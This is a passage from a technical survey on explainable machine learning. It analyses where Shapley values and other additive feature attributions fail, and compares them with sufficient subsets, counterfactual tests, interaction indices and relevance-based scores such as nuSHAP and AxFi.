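Other additive attributions have the same problem as the Shapley value. In both models, *a* and *b* are interchangeable and the scores must sum to 1, so any additive attribution that treats interchangeable features alike must give each of them 1/2. A LIME-style linear fit doesn't have to satisfy the sum, but with equal weights on the four possible masked inputs, it also has a slope of 1/2 for each feature in both models. Only the intercept differs (−1/4 for "and", 1/4 for "or"), and the intercept isn't any feature's score.

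### Many models, one pair of scores

Suppose a model outputs 0 when both features are masked, 1 when both are present, and some number *t* when only one is present. Feature *a* comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(t - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - t) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The *t* cancels, so the score is 1/2 for every value of *t*. "And" is the case *t* = 0, "or" is *t* = 1, and the average (*a* + *b*)/2 is *t* = 1/2.

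When *t* is negative, two words can both have positive scores even though each lowers the output by itself. For example, a sentiment model might output −1 for "not" alone, −1 for "bad" alone and +1 for "not bad". Adding "not" first lowers the output from 0 to −1, and adding it second raises the output from −1 to +1. Its average effect is +1/2, and so is that of "bad". A reader who saw only these scores would expect "bad" alone to be mildly positive.

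### How an interaction ends up in single scores

To see where the information goes, one can split *v* into a separate term for every set of features. These terms are called Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi, who described them in 1963:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For a single feature this is $v(\{a\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and for a pair it is $v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\emptyset)$. In general, $m(S)$ is the part of the joint effect of *S* that its members don't produce alone or in smaller groups. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes each dividend as an "and" relation, because it counts only when every feature in *S* is present. The dividends of all non-empty sets add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

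The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features in its set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

This follows from the conditions that define the Shapley value. Any *v* is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions, each of which is 1 if all the features in one set *S* are present and 0 otherwise. The members of *S* are interchangeable in such a function, so each scores 1/|*S*|. All other features score zero because they never change the function's value. A feature's score for *v* is the weighted sum of its scores for these functions.

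| Model | Dividend of each feature | Dividend of the pair | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/2 |
| average of *a* and *b* | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 + 0 |
| *a* or *b* | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/2 |
| "not bad" | −1 | 3 | −1 + 3/2 |

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) takes the equal division as proof that the Shapley value assigns credit fairly. It may well do so, but after the division a reader cannot tell from a score of 1/2 how much of it came from the pair.

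The example model, which outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1 or if *c* is 1, has three dividends that aren't zero. They are 1 for {*c*}, 1 for {*a*, *b*} and −1 for all three features together. The last one is negative because *c* and the pair are alternatives, and having both adds nothing. Therefore

$$\phi_c = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \phi_a = \phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

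A linear model that computes 2*c*/3 + *a*/6 + *b*/6 has the same scores as the example model. Masking *c* lowers the linear model's output from 1 to 1/3 but leaves the example model's output at 1.

An additive attribution has too few scores to preserve all the information in a value function. With 20 features, the value function has more than a million values besides the baseline output, and the attribution reduces them to 20 scores.

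### Effects that cancel

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the loss would matter to an auditor. An invented admissions model computes *g* + *d* − 2*gd* and admits the applicant if the result is above zero. Here *g* is −1 for male applicants and 1 for all others, and *d* is 1 or −1 depending on the department. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If *g* and *d* both average zero, the Shapley values for the woman's rejection are zero for both features, because each feature alone adds 1 and the interaction of −2 cancels this. Changing *g* alone flips the decision, so a counterfactual edit would expose the discrimination.

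They also compare $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ for the input (1, 1, 1), again with features that average zero. All three features score 1 in both models, but raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 1 to the first output and 2 to the second. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that people can learn little from Shapley values about models that aren't additive. If a model multiplies *d* independent features that each average zero, every feature scores *f*(*x*)/*d*, whatever its own value. If the values are 10, 0.1 and 1, for example, the product is 1 and each feature scores 1/3.

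Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a residual beside each Shapley value as a warning sign. The residual is zero exactly when the feature's marginal effect is the same whichever other features are present. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ it is zero for $x_1$ but not for $x_2$ or $x_3$. It is also zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$ taken as one set, so these two interact only with each other. But the experiments report the size of the residual, which doesn't show the kind of interaction. The size is the same for "and" as for "or" because their interactions differ only in sign.

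A residual can also come from correlations in the data, even when the model is additive. Kumar and colleagues consider the model $x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with a correlation of α between the two features. Under conditional sampling, which fills in a removed feature based on the kept ones, the scores are 1 + α and 3 − α, and the residuals grow in proportion to α. At a correlation of 1, both features score 2, although $x_2$ has three times the weight of $x_1$. Anyone who uses residuals to find interactions therefore has to check whether correlated features produced them.

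Equal scores with different causes also occur in trained models. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares a feature's effect in the full input with its effect when background values replace all the other features. It then gives the feature a label, such as "standalone" if the two effects are about equal, "amplified" if the other features strengthen it, or "redundant" if they could substitute for it. Oh used random forests, which average many decision trees, on four tabular datasets. Among pairs of entries whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%, between 45% and 57% had different labels, depending on the dataset. In two wines, alcohol content had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it was standalone for one and amplified for the other. Guessing the label from the SHAP value alone was right 37% of the time, worse than always guessing the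 most common label (47%).

These percentages depend on how large an effect must be to count, and Oh kept only the 812 of 3,360 entries that had a confident label and a noticeable effect. They are good evidence that the problem is common in such models, but they don't measure how common it is in general.

### When the scores are enough

If a model is additive, all dividends of two or more features are zero, and the scores determine the sets. Suppose four features *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* contribute 5, 3, 2 and −1 to a baseline output of 0, and τ is 6. A set is sufficient under masking if its contributions sum to at least 6, so the minimal sufficient sets are {*p*, *q*} and {*p*, *r*}. The full output is 9, and a set flips the prediction if removing it lowers the output by more than 3, so the minimal flip sets are {*p*} and {*q*, *r*}.

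The SIS search would return only {*p*, *q*} here, because it never uses a feature twice. The four scores are more informative than that set. Carter and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the first set consists of the features with the largest contributions. This still holds if the model passes its weighted sum through an increasing function, and no feature that counts against the prediction appears in any set.

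The ranking has to suit the kind of sufficiency, though. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the output and would add 0 at worst, while another adds 1 but could subtract 4. The prediction holds if the total is at least 0. Fixing only the first feature allows the total to fall to −1, while fixing only the second guarantees at least 1. The second feature is therefore sufficient whatever value the other takes, even though it has the lower score against a zero baseline. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* instead ranks features by how far each could lower the output. It covers networks that add up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. Replacing a feature in a sufficient set with one that has a larger possible drop keeps the set sufficient, so the top-ranked features form the smallest sufficient set. A binary search finds how many features are needed, with few calls to a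 verifier.

This shortcut works only when features don't interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extends such networks with terms that depend on several features. Even with a fixed limit on the number of features per term, finding the smallest sufficient set is then as hard as for networks in general, and in the worst case takes exponentially many calls to a verifier. The problem is easier if the terms overlap little, or if sufficiency is replaced by a stricter test that lets a feature outside the set take different values in different terms at once. Sets that pass this test are always sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

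Anchors on linear text classifiers also follow the scores. Lopardo and colleagues show that, to a good approximation, an exhaustive search adds words in order of the classifier's weight for the word times the word's rarity, until the rule is precise enough. They also ran the official software on logistic models for three sets of reviews. The overlap between an anchor and the same number of top-ranked words averaged 0.69 for restaurant reviews but 0.35 and 0.32 for the other two sets. When the model's confidence was below 0.75, the overlaps rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. So when a prediction is confident, a word missing from the anchor may still have a high score, even in a linear model.

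### A set does not prove an interaction

Sets can be ambiguous too. With τ = 1, "*a* and *b*" and the average (*a* + *b*)/2 have the same minimal sufficient set, {*a*, *b*}, and the same minimal flip sets, {*a*} and {*b*}, although the average contains no interaction. A minimal set with several features shows only that no smaller part of it reaches τ, which can also happen when separate contributions add up. "Not bad" also has these sets, so the sets don't reveal that each word is negative alone.

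For two features, a few more runs of the model are enough to tell these cases apart. Measuring the output with only *a*, with only *b* and with neither lets one calculate the dividend of the pair, which is 1 for "and", 0 for the average and 3 for "not bad". Lowering τ also separates "and" from the average. At τ = 0.5, either feature is enough for the average, while "and" still needs both. Knowing every sufficient set at every threshold would determine *v* completely, because $v(S)$ is the highest τ at which *S* is sufficient. Sets lose information because people normally look at only one threshold and a few sets.

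Larger sets take more runs to check. The SISs for small photographs had about 25 pixels, and calculating the dividend of all 25 would take $2^{25}$ runs, or about 34 million. A faster test starts from the sufficient set and masks each pixel and each pair of pixels in turn, which takes 326 runs. If masking two pixels together changes the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, they interact. If the change equals that sum, they might still interact when other pixels are missing.

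The answer also depends on which output one explains. If the output is the decision, 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", then accepting when (*a* + *b*)/2 reaches 1 is the same function as "*a* and *b*", so the interaction is real. Converting a score to a probability can also create an interaction. Suppose a classifier's score starts at −3, each of two features adds 2, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability. The probabilities are 0.05 with neither feature, 0.27 with one and 0.73 with both. The interaction is 0.24 on the probability scale and zero on the score scale. For a rejected applicant, the decision is what matters, and {*a*, *b*} describes it correctly. A researcher who wants to know whether a network combines two pieces of evidence should test the score before any threshold or conversion.

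### How wrong single-feature scores must be

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, try to measure the failure of single-feature scores. Give each of *d* features any score $\alpha_i$. The insertion error of a set *S* is the gap between the rise in output when only *S* is present and the sum of its scores, and the deletion error is the same gap for the fall in output when *S* is removed:

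$$\Bigl|v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i\Bigr|, \qquad \Bigl|v(N) - v(N \setminus S) - \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i\Bigr|.$$

The total error is the sum of the errors over all $2^d$ sets of features. You et al. prove lower bounds on the total deletion error for an "and" of $d$ features and on the total insertion error for a sum of two "ands" that share a third of the features. After calculating the bounds for up to 20 features, they conjecture that the deletion bound grows roughly as $e^{0.665d}$ and the insertion bound roughly as $e^{0.198d}$. They conclude that models built from single-feature terms can't handle data with many correlated features.

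The average error per set shrinks as features are added, even though both total errors grow exponentially, because the number of sets, $2^d = e^{0.693d}$, grows faster than either total. By the fitted curves, the average is about 0.18 for deletion with 20 features and 0.0005 for insertion with 18.

For the "and", the smallest possible total can be worked out exactly. The features are interchangeable, so equal scores do as well as any, and for even *d* the best choice is 2/*d* each. The total deletion error is then

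$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1,$$

which is 184,755 for 20 features, or 0.18 per set. For 100 features it is about 0.08 per set.

The average is also misleading in the other direction. With 20 features, the best scores are 0.1 each. Removing ten features lowers the output by 1, as the scores predict, but removing just one also lowers it by 1, when its score predicts a drop of only 0.1. Most sets contain about half the features, so sets of that size dominate the average, while the error is largest for changes to a single feature, which people ask about most often.

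Insertion error is an even weaker test, because an explanation that scores every feature zero does better on it than it should. With two "ands" over 18 features, nearly every set leaves both incomplete and the output at 0, so all-zero scores have a total error of just 128 over 262,144 sets. For a single "and", You et al. prove that all-zero scores have a total error of at most 1.

Their positive result is more useful. If the output is a polynomial whose terms involve *m* different groups of features, one score per group is enough for zero insertion and deletion error. A group's score counts towards insertion only if the whole group is present. For features that are either present or absent, these scores are the Harsanyi dividends.

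An explanation with zero error can still be long. An "and" needs one group and the example model needs three, but an "or" of ten features needs 1,023, one for every non-empty set of features. The same "or" has only ten minimal sufficient sets, each with one feature, and one minimal flip set. When there are many alternatives, sufficient sets and flip sets are far more compact than group scores.

Weiqiu You and colleagues also built a network on this idea. It selects up to 20 groups, each with 20% of the input's features, runs an existing model on each group and adds up the weighted results. The theorem shows that suitable groups exist for a polynomial, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. A group's weight doesn't show how the features inside it work together.

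### Scores for interactions

Interaction indices are a compromise between one score per feature and one dividend per set. They give scores to single features and to small groups, usually pairs. The basic quantity is how much the effect of *i* changes when *j* is present:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this over the sets of other features that might already be there:

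$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(S).$$

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) reads a positive value as a sign that the two features complement each other and a negative value as a sign that they are redundant. In the example model, the index is 1/2 for *a* and *b*, and −1/2 for *c* with either of them. These values correctly suggest that *a* and *b* work together and that *c* can replace them.

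The Shapley interaction scores don't sum to the change in output, so Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed an index whose scores do. Its pairwise version gives each single feature only the effect of adding it to the empty input, and divides every dividend of two or more features equally among the pairs of those features. For the example model, the scores are 1 for *c*, 0 for *a* and *b* alone, 2/3 for the pair *a* and *b*, and −1/3 for each of the other pairs. In a sentence saying that fans of detective stories "won't be disappointed", the index showed a strong interaction due to the negation.

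The choice of interaction index can determine whether the scores distinguish two functions. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote of three features, which outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. No feature has any effect alone, yet the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair. Each pair has a dividend of 1, but the three features together have a dividend of −2, and the index adds half of that to each pair, which brings the pair's score to zero. The single Shapley values are 1/3 each, so the vote and the average of the three features get the same scores. Sufficient subsets distinguish them, because with τ = 1 any two features are enough for the vote, while the average needs all three. The newer index also distinguishes them, with 1/3 for each pair in the vote and zero in the average.

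Oh gives two cases that no pairwise index of this type can tell apart by itself. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be "high" half the time. In the first case, the model outputs 1 if either input is high, and both are. In the second, it outputs 1 only if both are high, but only $x_1$ is. In both cases the interaction is −0.25 and the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.125, although $x_2$ makes $x_1$ unnecessary in the first and prevents it from having any effect in the second. When Oh tried to identify the two cases in trained models from the Shapley value of $x_1$ and the interaction alone, the accuracy was zero for both. Adding the sign of the Shapley value of $x_2$, which here is 0.125 in the first case and −0.375 in the second, raised the accuracy to between 75% and 99%. Minimal sufficient sets also distinguish the cases, because $x_1$ alone is enough for the first prediction but is in no minimal set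 for the second.

Scoring larger groups of features removes more of the ambiguity. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), *n*-Shapley values, a family of indices, recover the exact dividends once they cover groups of every size. But 100 features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and exact values require the output for all $2^{100}$ sets. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes existing estimates as either slow or inaccurate.

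Dividends are also sensitive to noise, as *SPEX* (2025) points out. The dividend of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so small independent errors grow about 32-fold. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter, fits a different, more stable decomposition, and derives the "and" terms from it. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SPEX as the first robust method to reach about 1,000 features.

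A simpler shortcut is to look for interactions only among the features with the highest individual scores, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did for text. This would fail on the admissions model because the two interacting features both score zero.

One can also test every pair only at the full input. For 100 features this takes 5,051 runs, almost the same number as one pass of BackSelect, the first stage of the SIS search. In the example model, this test shows that *c* can replace *a* or *b*, but it detects no interaction between *a* and *b*, because *c* keeps the output at 1 whether or not they are masked. The SIS search finds the pair because it masks *c* before looking for a second set.

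## Whether high-scoring features are sufficient or necessary

People who read a list of feature scores usually assume that the top few features are the ones that matter. That could mean the features are sufficient to keep the prediction, or that they are necessary, so changing them would flip it. The definition of an additive score guarantees neither, so researchers have to test how often top-scoring features have these properties. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues tested this with counterfactual edits in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*.

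### Causes by degree

Their definitions come from Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality, which concerns the causes of a single event. Here the event is the prediction $y^*$, and the possible causes are feature values. A set of feature values is an actual cause of $y^*$ if it meets three conditions:

1. The input has those values, and the model predicts $y^*$.
2. Under some setting of the other features, the model predicts $y^*$ with those values but not with some alternative values.
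3. No smaller set inside it meets the first two conditions.

A but-for cause is an actual cause that flips the prediction when it is changed and all other features keep their original values. The example model outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1 or if *c* is 1. When all three are 1, each feature is an actual cause, but none is a but-for cause. Changing *a* flips the output if *b* stays at 1 and *c* is set to 0, but changing *a* alone leaves the output at 1 because *c* is still 1.

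An ideal explanation would be necessary and sufficient under every setting of the other features. Mothilal and colleagues thought that real models rarely allow one, so they defined two probabilities for a feature $x_j$ with value *a*:

$$\alpha = \Pr(x_j = a \text{ is a cause of } y^* \mid x_j = a,\; y = y^*), \qquad \beta = \Pr(y = y^* \mid x_j \leftarrow a).$$

The arrow means setting the feature to *a*, whatever its value was before. α measures necessity and β measures sufficiency, much as an anchor's precision does. For counterfactual edits, only but-for causes count, so α becomes the share of possible changes to $x_j$ alone that flip the prediction.

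"Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations" argues that counterfactual edits reflect how necessary a feature's value is for the prediction (α), while LIME and Shapley values reflect how sufficient it is (β). In its example, a model takes two features that range from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 if $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5$. When both features are 1, LIME and SHAP give $x_1$ the higher score because of its larger weight. But lowering $x_2$ to 0.49 flips the prediction, just as lowering $x_1$ to 0.88 does.

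A feature can have the same score in two models but a different β in each. A LIME-style fit estimates how much β changes when the feature takes another value. If *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the fit therefore gives *a* the same score in "*a* and *b*" as in "*a* or *b*", but β for *a* = 1 is 1/2 in the first model and 1 in the second.

### Testing scores by restricting the edits

To test whether a feature is necessary, Mothilal and colleagues let the search change only that feature. To test whether it is sufficient, they fix the feature and let the search change everything else. Suppose the search should find *k* edits for each of *N* inputs. Let $U_j$ be the number of different edits that flip the prediction by changing only feature *j*, $U_{-j}$ the number found without changing *j*, and *U* the number found with no restriction. Then

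$$\text{necessity}(j) = \frac{U_j}{kN}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}(j) = \frac{U - U_{-j}}{kN}.$$

The second formula compares against *U* because the search sometimes fails even when it can change every feature.

They applied this test to the features that LIME or SHAP ranked first, second and third, using 200 test inputs per dataset and asking for one to eight edits per input.

| Dataset (features) | Necessity of top-ranked features | Sufficiency |
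|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income (8) | mostly low | near 0 |
| German-Credit (20) | never above 50%, often below 30% | near 0 |
| LendingClub (8) | near 100% for LIME's first feature with one edit, lower with more | below 20% with DiCE |
| Hospital triage (222) | LIME's third feature almost twice as high as its first or second | near 0 |

The exception, LendingClub, has one dominant feature, a grade that the lender assigns to each loan to indicate how likely repayment is. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Its necessity fell as the researchers asked for more edits, partly because the grade has only seven levels. Changing it alone can produce at most six different edits, so when eight are requested, its necessity can't exceed 75%. For a yes-or-no feature, the limit would be 12.5%. The results for a single edit are therefore the best guide to necessity.

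The low sufficiency figures are weak evidence against LIME and SHAP. The search looks for any change to the other features that flips the prediction, so the test is close to requiring that the prediction hold whatever values those features take. Few single features would pass, whichever method chose them. Fixing the top three features together also gave low figures, which is a little more informative.

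On German-Credit, changing the 17 features outside the top three flipped almost every prediction, but this compares 17 features with three. Comparing single features is fairer, and on the three smaller datasets, higher-ranked features were generally more necessary. The exception was LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education.

The hospital model is a neural network that uses 13 triage measures, 9 demographic details and 200 possible complaints to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted. LIME's third-ranked feature did well because in about 26% of cases it was the triage nurse's severity rating, and changing that rating often changed the prediction. LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated on this dataset. Someone using only LIME might conclude that demographic details hardly mattered, but DiCE's edits showed that changing them could alter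 the prediction. Mothilal and colleagues add that such details may be legitimate evidence in health care.

They also scored each feature by the share of edits that changed it. On German-Credit, the number of existing credits and the number of dependants were the two highest-scoring features for 98% of inputs, but LIME ranked them only 13th and 18th. These scores had a correlation below 0.25 with LIME's and SHAP's, and it was sometimes negative. DiCE deliberately spreads its changes over different features, and a simple count gives equal weight to changes that helped flip the prediction and changes that did nothing. The results therefore do not show that LIME and SHAP missed important features.

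### When counting changes gives Shapley values

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, adjust both methods and prove that, under certain conditions, counting how often counterfactuals change each feature gives the same scores as Shapley values. In the adjusted count, a counterfactual that changes *c* features gives each of them 1/*c* instead of 1, and a feature's score is its average over all the counterfactuals. The adjusted Shapley values use the counterfactuals as the baseline and set the output to 1 for the original prediction and 0 for any other. Both sets of scores then sum to 1.

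The scores can still differ. In one example, a model outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 and either $x_2$ is 1 or both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 1; $x_5$ has no effect. A counterfactual changes all five features from 1 to 0. The normalised count gives each feature 1/5, while the Shapley values for $x_1$ to $x_5$ are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

The Shapley values and the count agree if every counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that undoing one or more of its changes always restores the original prediction. To calculate the Shapley values, one restores the changed features in random order. The first one restored raises the output from 0 to 1, and the rest add nothing. Each of the *c* changed features is equally likely to come first, so each contributes 1/*c* on average, which is also its score in the count.

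It is always possible to trim a counterfactual to a maximally sparse one. In the five-feature example, it is enough to change $x_1$ alone, or $x_2$ together with $x_3$ or $x_4$. (The paper lists $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3, x_4\}$ instead, but these are the minimal sufficient sets.)

Trimming also changes the Shapley values. In the example model, a counterfactual that sets all three features to 0 gives Shapley values of 2/3 for *c* and 1/6 each for *a* and *b*. Trimming it gives two counterfactuals, one that changes *a* and *c* and one that changes *b* and *c*. Both methods then give 1/2 to *c* and 1/4 each to *a* and *b*.

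Trimming can make a counterfactual implausible. Suppose a lender rejects a 22-year-old with one year in the job, and the counterfactual is a real 45-year-old with 20 years in the job whom the lender accepted. If the model ignores age, trimming changes the age back to 22 but keeps the 20 years in the job. The prediction still flips, but the counterfactual now describes a person who cannot exist.

Albini and colleagues tested these steps on boosted-tree models for three tabular datasets, using each input's 100 nearest real examples with the opposite prediction as counterfactuals. Normalising the counts hardly changed the ranking of features, with a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. Trimming changed the ranking much more, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.77 for counts and 0.43 to 0.84 for Shapley values. On Lending Club, trimming also made changes based on the scores less plausible. Real examples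 tend to differ from the input in many features, so untrimmed counts probably look worse in this test than they would with edits designed to change little.

### Important features that score zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make a more basic objection to Shapley values, which applies even when the calculation is exact. Their argument has five steps:

1. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, where "sufficient" means that the prediction holds whatever values the other features take. By the hitting-set result, these are also the features that belong to some minimal flip set.
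2. An irrelevant feature has no bearing on the prediction, since it is never needed to guarantee or flip it.
3. People read a Shapley value as the importance of a feature for the prediction, and read zero as no importance.
4. For some models, irrelevant features have non-zero Shapley values, and relevant features have a value of zero.
5. Shapley values can therefore mislead people about which features matter.

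A feature is irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient subset. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that Shapley values can give too much importance to irrelevant features and too little to relevant ones for the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features, there are models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs in which irrelevant features score higher than relevant ones.

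A two-feature classifier from a family that Marques-Silva and colleagues describe has both faults. Its classes are numbered 0, 1 and 4.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input is the last row. As long as $x_1$ is 1, the class is 1, so $\{x_1\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The value function $v(S)$ is the average output over all inputs that share the kept features, with every input equally likely:

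$$v(\emptyset) = 1.5, \quad v(\{x_1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{x_2\}) = 0.5, \quad v(\{x_1, x_2\}) = 1.$$

The Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 1.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 1.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = -\tfrac12.$$

The feature that determines the prediction scores zero, and the irrelevant one gets all the weight.

This example relies on treating class numbers as quantities. If class 4 were called class 2, the scores would be 1/4 and −1/4. If the output were 1 for the predicted class and 0 for any other, the scores would be 1/2 and 0, which is what Marques-Silva and Huang would want. People usually apply SHAP to the probability of a class, so the problem would not normally arise in this form.

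But the problem can occur without numbered classes. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has no past default or who passes three other checks. An applicant with a default passes all three checks. The checks guarantee approval, so the default is irrelevant. If all 16 combinations of the four features are equally likely, the Shapley value is 15/64 for each check and −17/64 for the default, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

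Marques-Silva and colleagues later constructed examples with continuous inputs and outputs, including some in which the output can't change abruptly. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports misleading scores in publicly available decision trees and decision diagrams. So the problem also occurs outside constructed examples, but none of these papers establishes how common it is in the models people use.

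### A different question, or the wrong value function

One reply is that Shapley values measure something other than relevance. In the lending example, a default lowers the chance of approval on average, and the negative score reflects this. A loan officer might want to know that the applicant was approved despite the default. The second step of the argument is therefore the weakest, since a feature can affect a prediction without being needed to guarantee or flip it. Mothilal and colleagues similarly do not regard the disagreements they found as a fault of either kind of method, and they suggest checking for necessity when people need advice on how to change a decision.

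This reply is less convincing for relevant features that score zero. In the two-feature classifier, $x_1$ lowers the average output by 0.5 when it comes first and raises it by 0.5 when it comes second. Its score is zero because these effects cancel, but a reader would naturally take a zero score to mean that the feature has no effect.

The other reply comes from the critics themselves, Marques-Silva and colleagues, who blame the value function rather than Shapley's formula. When $v(S)$ is an average output, the scores depend on the model's outputs for inputs that have little to do with the prediction. They also reject fixed baselines, because with a baseline of zeros the scores for the two-feature classifier are −1 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first.

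### Repaired scores

Their alternative, which they call nuSHAP, keeps the formula and uses the value function

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient whatever values the other features take,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so irrelevant features score zero. Every relevant feature completes at least one minimal sufficient set, so it scores above zero. The scores don't depend on how the classes are numbered. In the two-feature classifier, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. In the lending example, each check scores 1/3 and the default scores 0.

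Like ordinary Shapley values, the repaired scores are the same for "*a* and *b*" as for "*a* or *b*". They also no longer show that the default counted against the applicant.

Proving sufficiency is too slow for most models, so the nuSHAP software checks it against a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled input that shares its values gets the same prediction. The software estimates the Shapley values by adding features in many random orders. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using the inputs that SHAP had sampled. They scored the overlap between the top five features from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the highest positions. The average score ranged from 0.84 on a dataset with four features to 0.00 on MNIST, and they concluded that the rankings were essentially uncorrelated.

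That conclusion is too strong. They were surprised that the overlap never reached 1, but two identical rankings score $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 0.97, if the measure stops after five positions. With four features, the maximum is 0.94. The highest overlaps they report on the smallest datasets equal these maximums.

The results for large inputs are also hard to interpret. For MNIST, the software used about 2,900 samples to represent all possible values of 784 pixels, so a small set of pixels could pass the check just because the samples happened to include no counterexample. The check was almost exact on two datasets with six yes-or-no features, where the sample covered nearly all 64 possible inputs. The average overlaps on those datasets were 0.53 and 0.70. The rankings therefore differ noticeably, but a low overlap counts against SHAP only if one already accepts relevance as the right standard.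 Létoffé and colleagues, who review this work in 2026, want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP, but these experiments alone don't justify that.

The value function $v_a$ gives no credit to a set that rules out most flips but not all. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, therefore propose a finer-grained score called AxFi. For each minimal flip set $Y_i$, they count the inputs that flip the prediction by changing exactly the features in $Y_i$. With $w_i$ for this count and *m* for the number of minimal flip sets, the Shapley version of the score is

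$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\, j \in Y_i} \frac{w_i}{|Y_i|}.$$

In their example, the flip sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have counts of 1, 4 and 2, so features 1, 2 and 3 score 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Again, only relevant features have non-zero scores.

In the example model, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} each have a count of 1. AxFi gives 1/2 to *c* and 1/4 each to *a* and *b*, the same scores as the trimmed counterfactuals. This follows from Albini and colleagues' theorem. The inputs that AxFi counts are all maximally sparse counterfactuals, so AxFi is the normalised count over all of them, up to a constant factor. It is therefore proportional to a Shapley value that uses those counterfactuals as baselines and the decision as output. This supports the critics' view that the value function causes the problem, and means that SHAP with a different baseline and output can produce scores that respect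 relevance.

Finding every minimal flip set can take a long time. For decision trees, Huang and colleagues calculated AxFi in less than 0.01 seconds per input. For boosted trees on a dataset of vehicles, it took 493 seconds, compared with 0.001 for SHAP, even though they estimated the counts by sampling. For one prediction of reoffending, AxFi and SHAP both gave their four highest scores to age, prison violations, earlier offences and whether the crime was against property, but in different orders. SHAP gave scores near zero to marital status and whether the crime was against a person, while AxFi gave both moderate scores.

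### A test on oil and gas prospects

In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (2025), Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues adapted Mothilal and colleagues' test to models that predict whether drilling will find oil or gas. The inputs were 35 attributes of each site, including experts' grades of patterns in seismic data. Finding good edits with DiCE is difficult when there are many features, so they changed feature values directly. To measure necessity, they changed one feature and counted how often the prediction flipped. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from a reference site to sites with the opposite prediction and counted how often the prediction changed to match the reference site's.

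Higher-ranked features were expected to be both more necessary and more sufficient. LIME's and SHAP's rankings failed the necessity test on the same two of four models, a naive Bayes classifier and a combination of three models. In both, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first. The two failures are hardly independent, because the naive Bayes classifier had five of the seven votes in the combination. For sufficiency, SHAP's rankings matched the expectation well on all four models.

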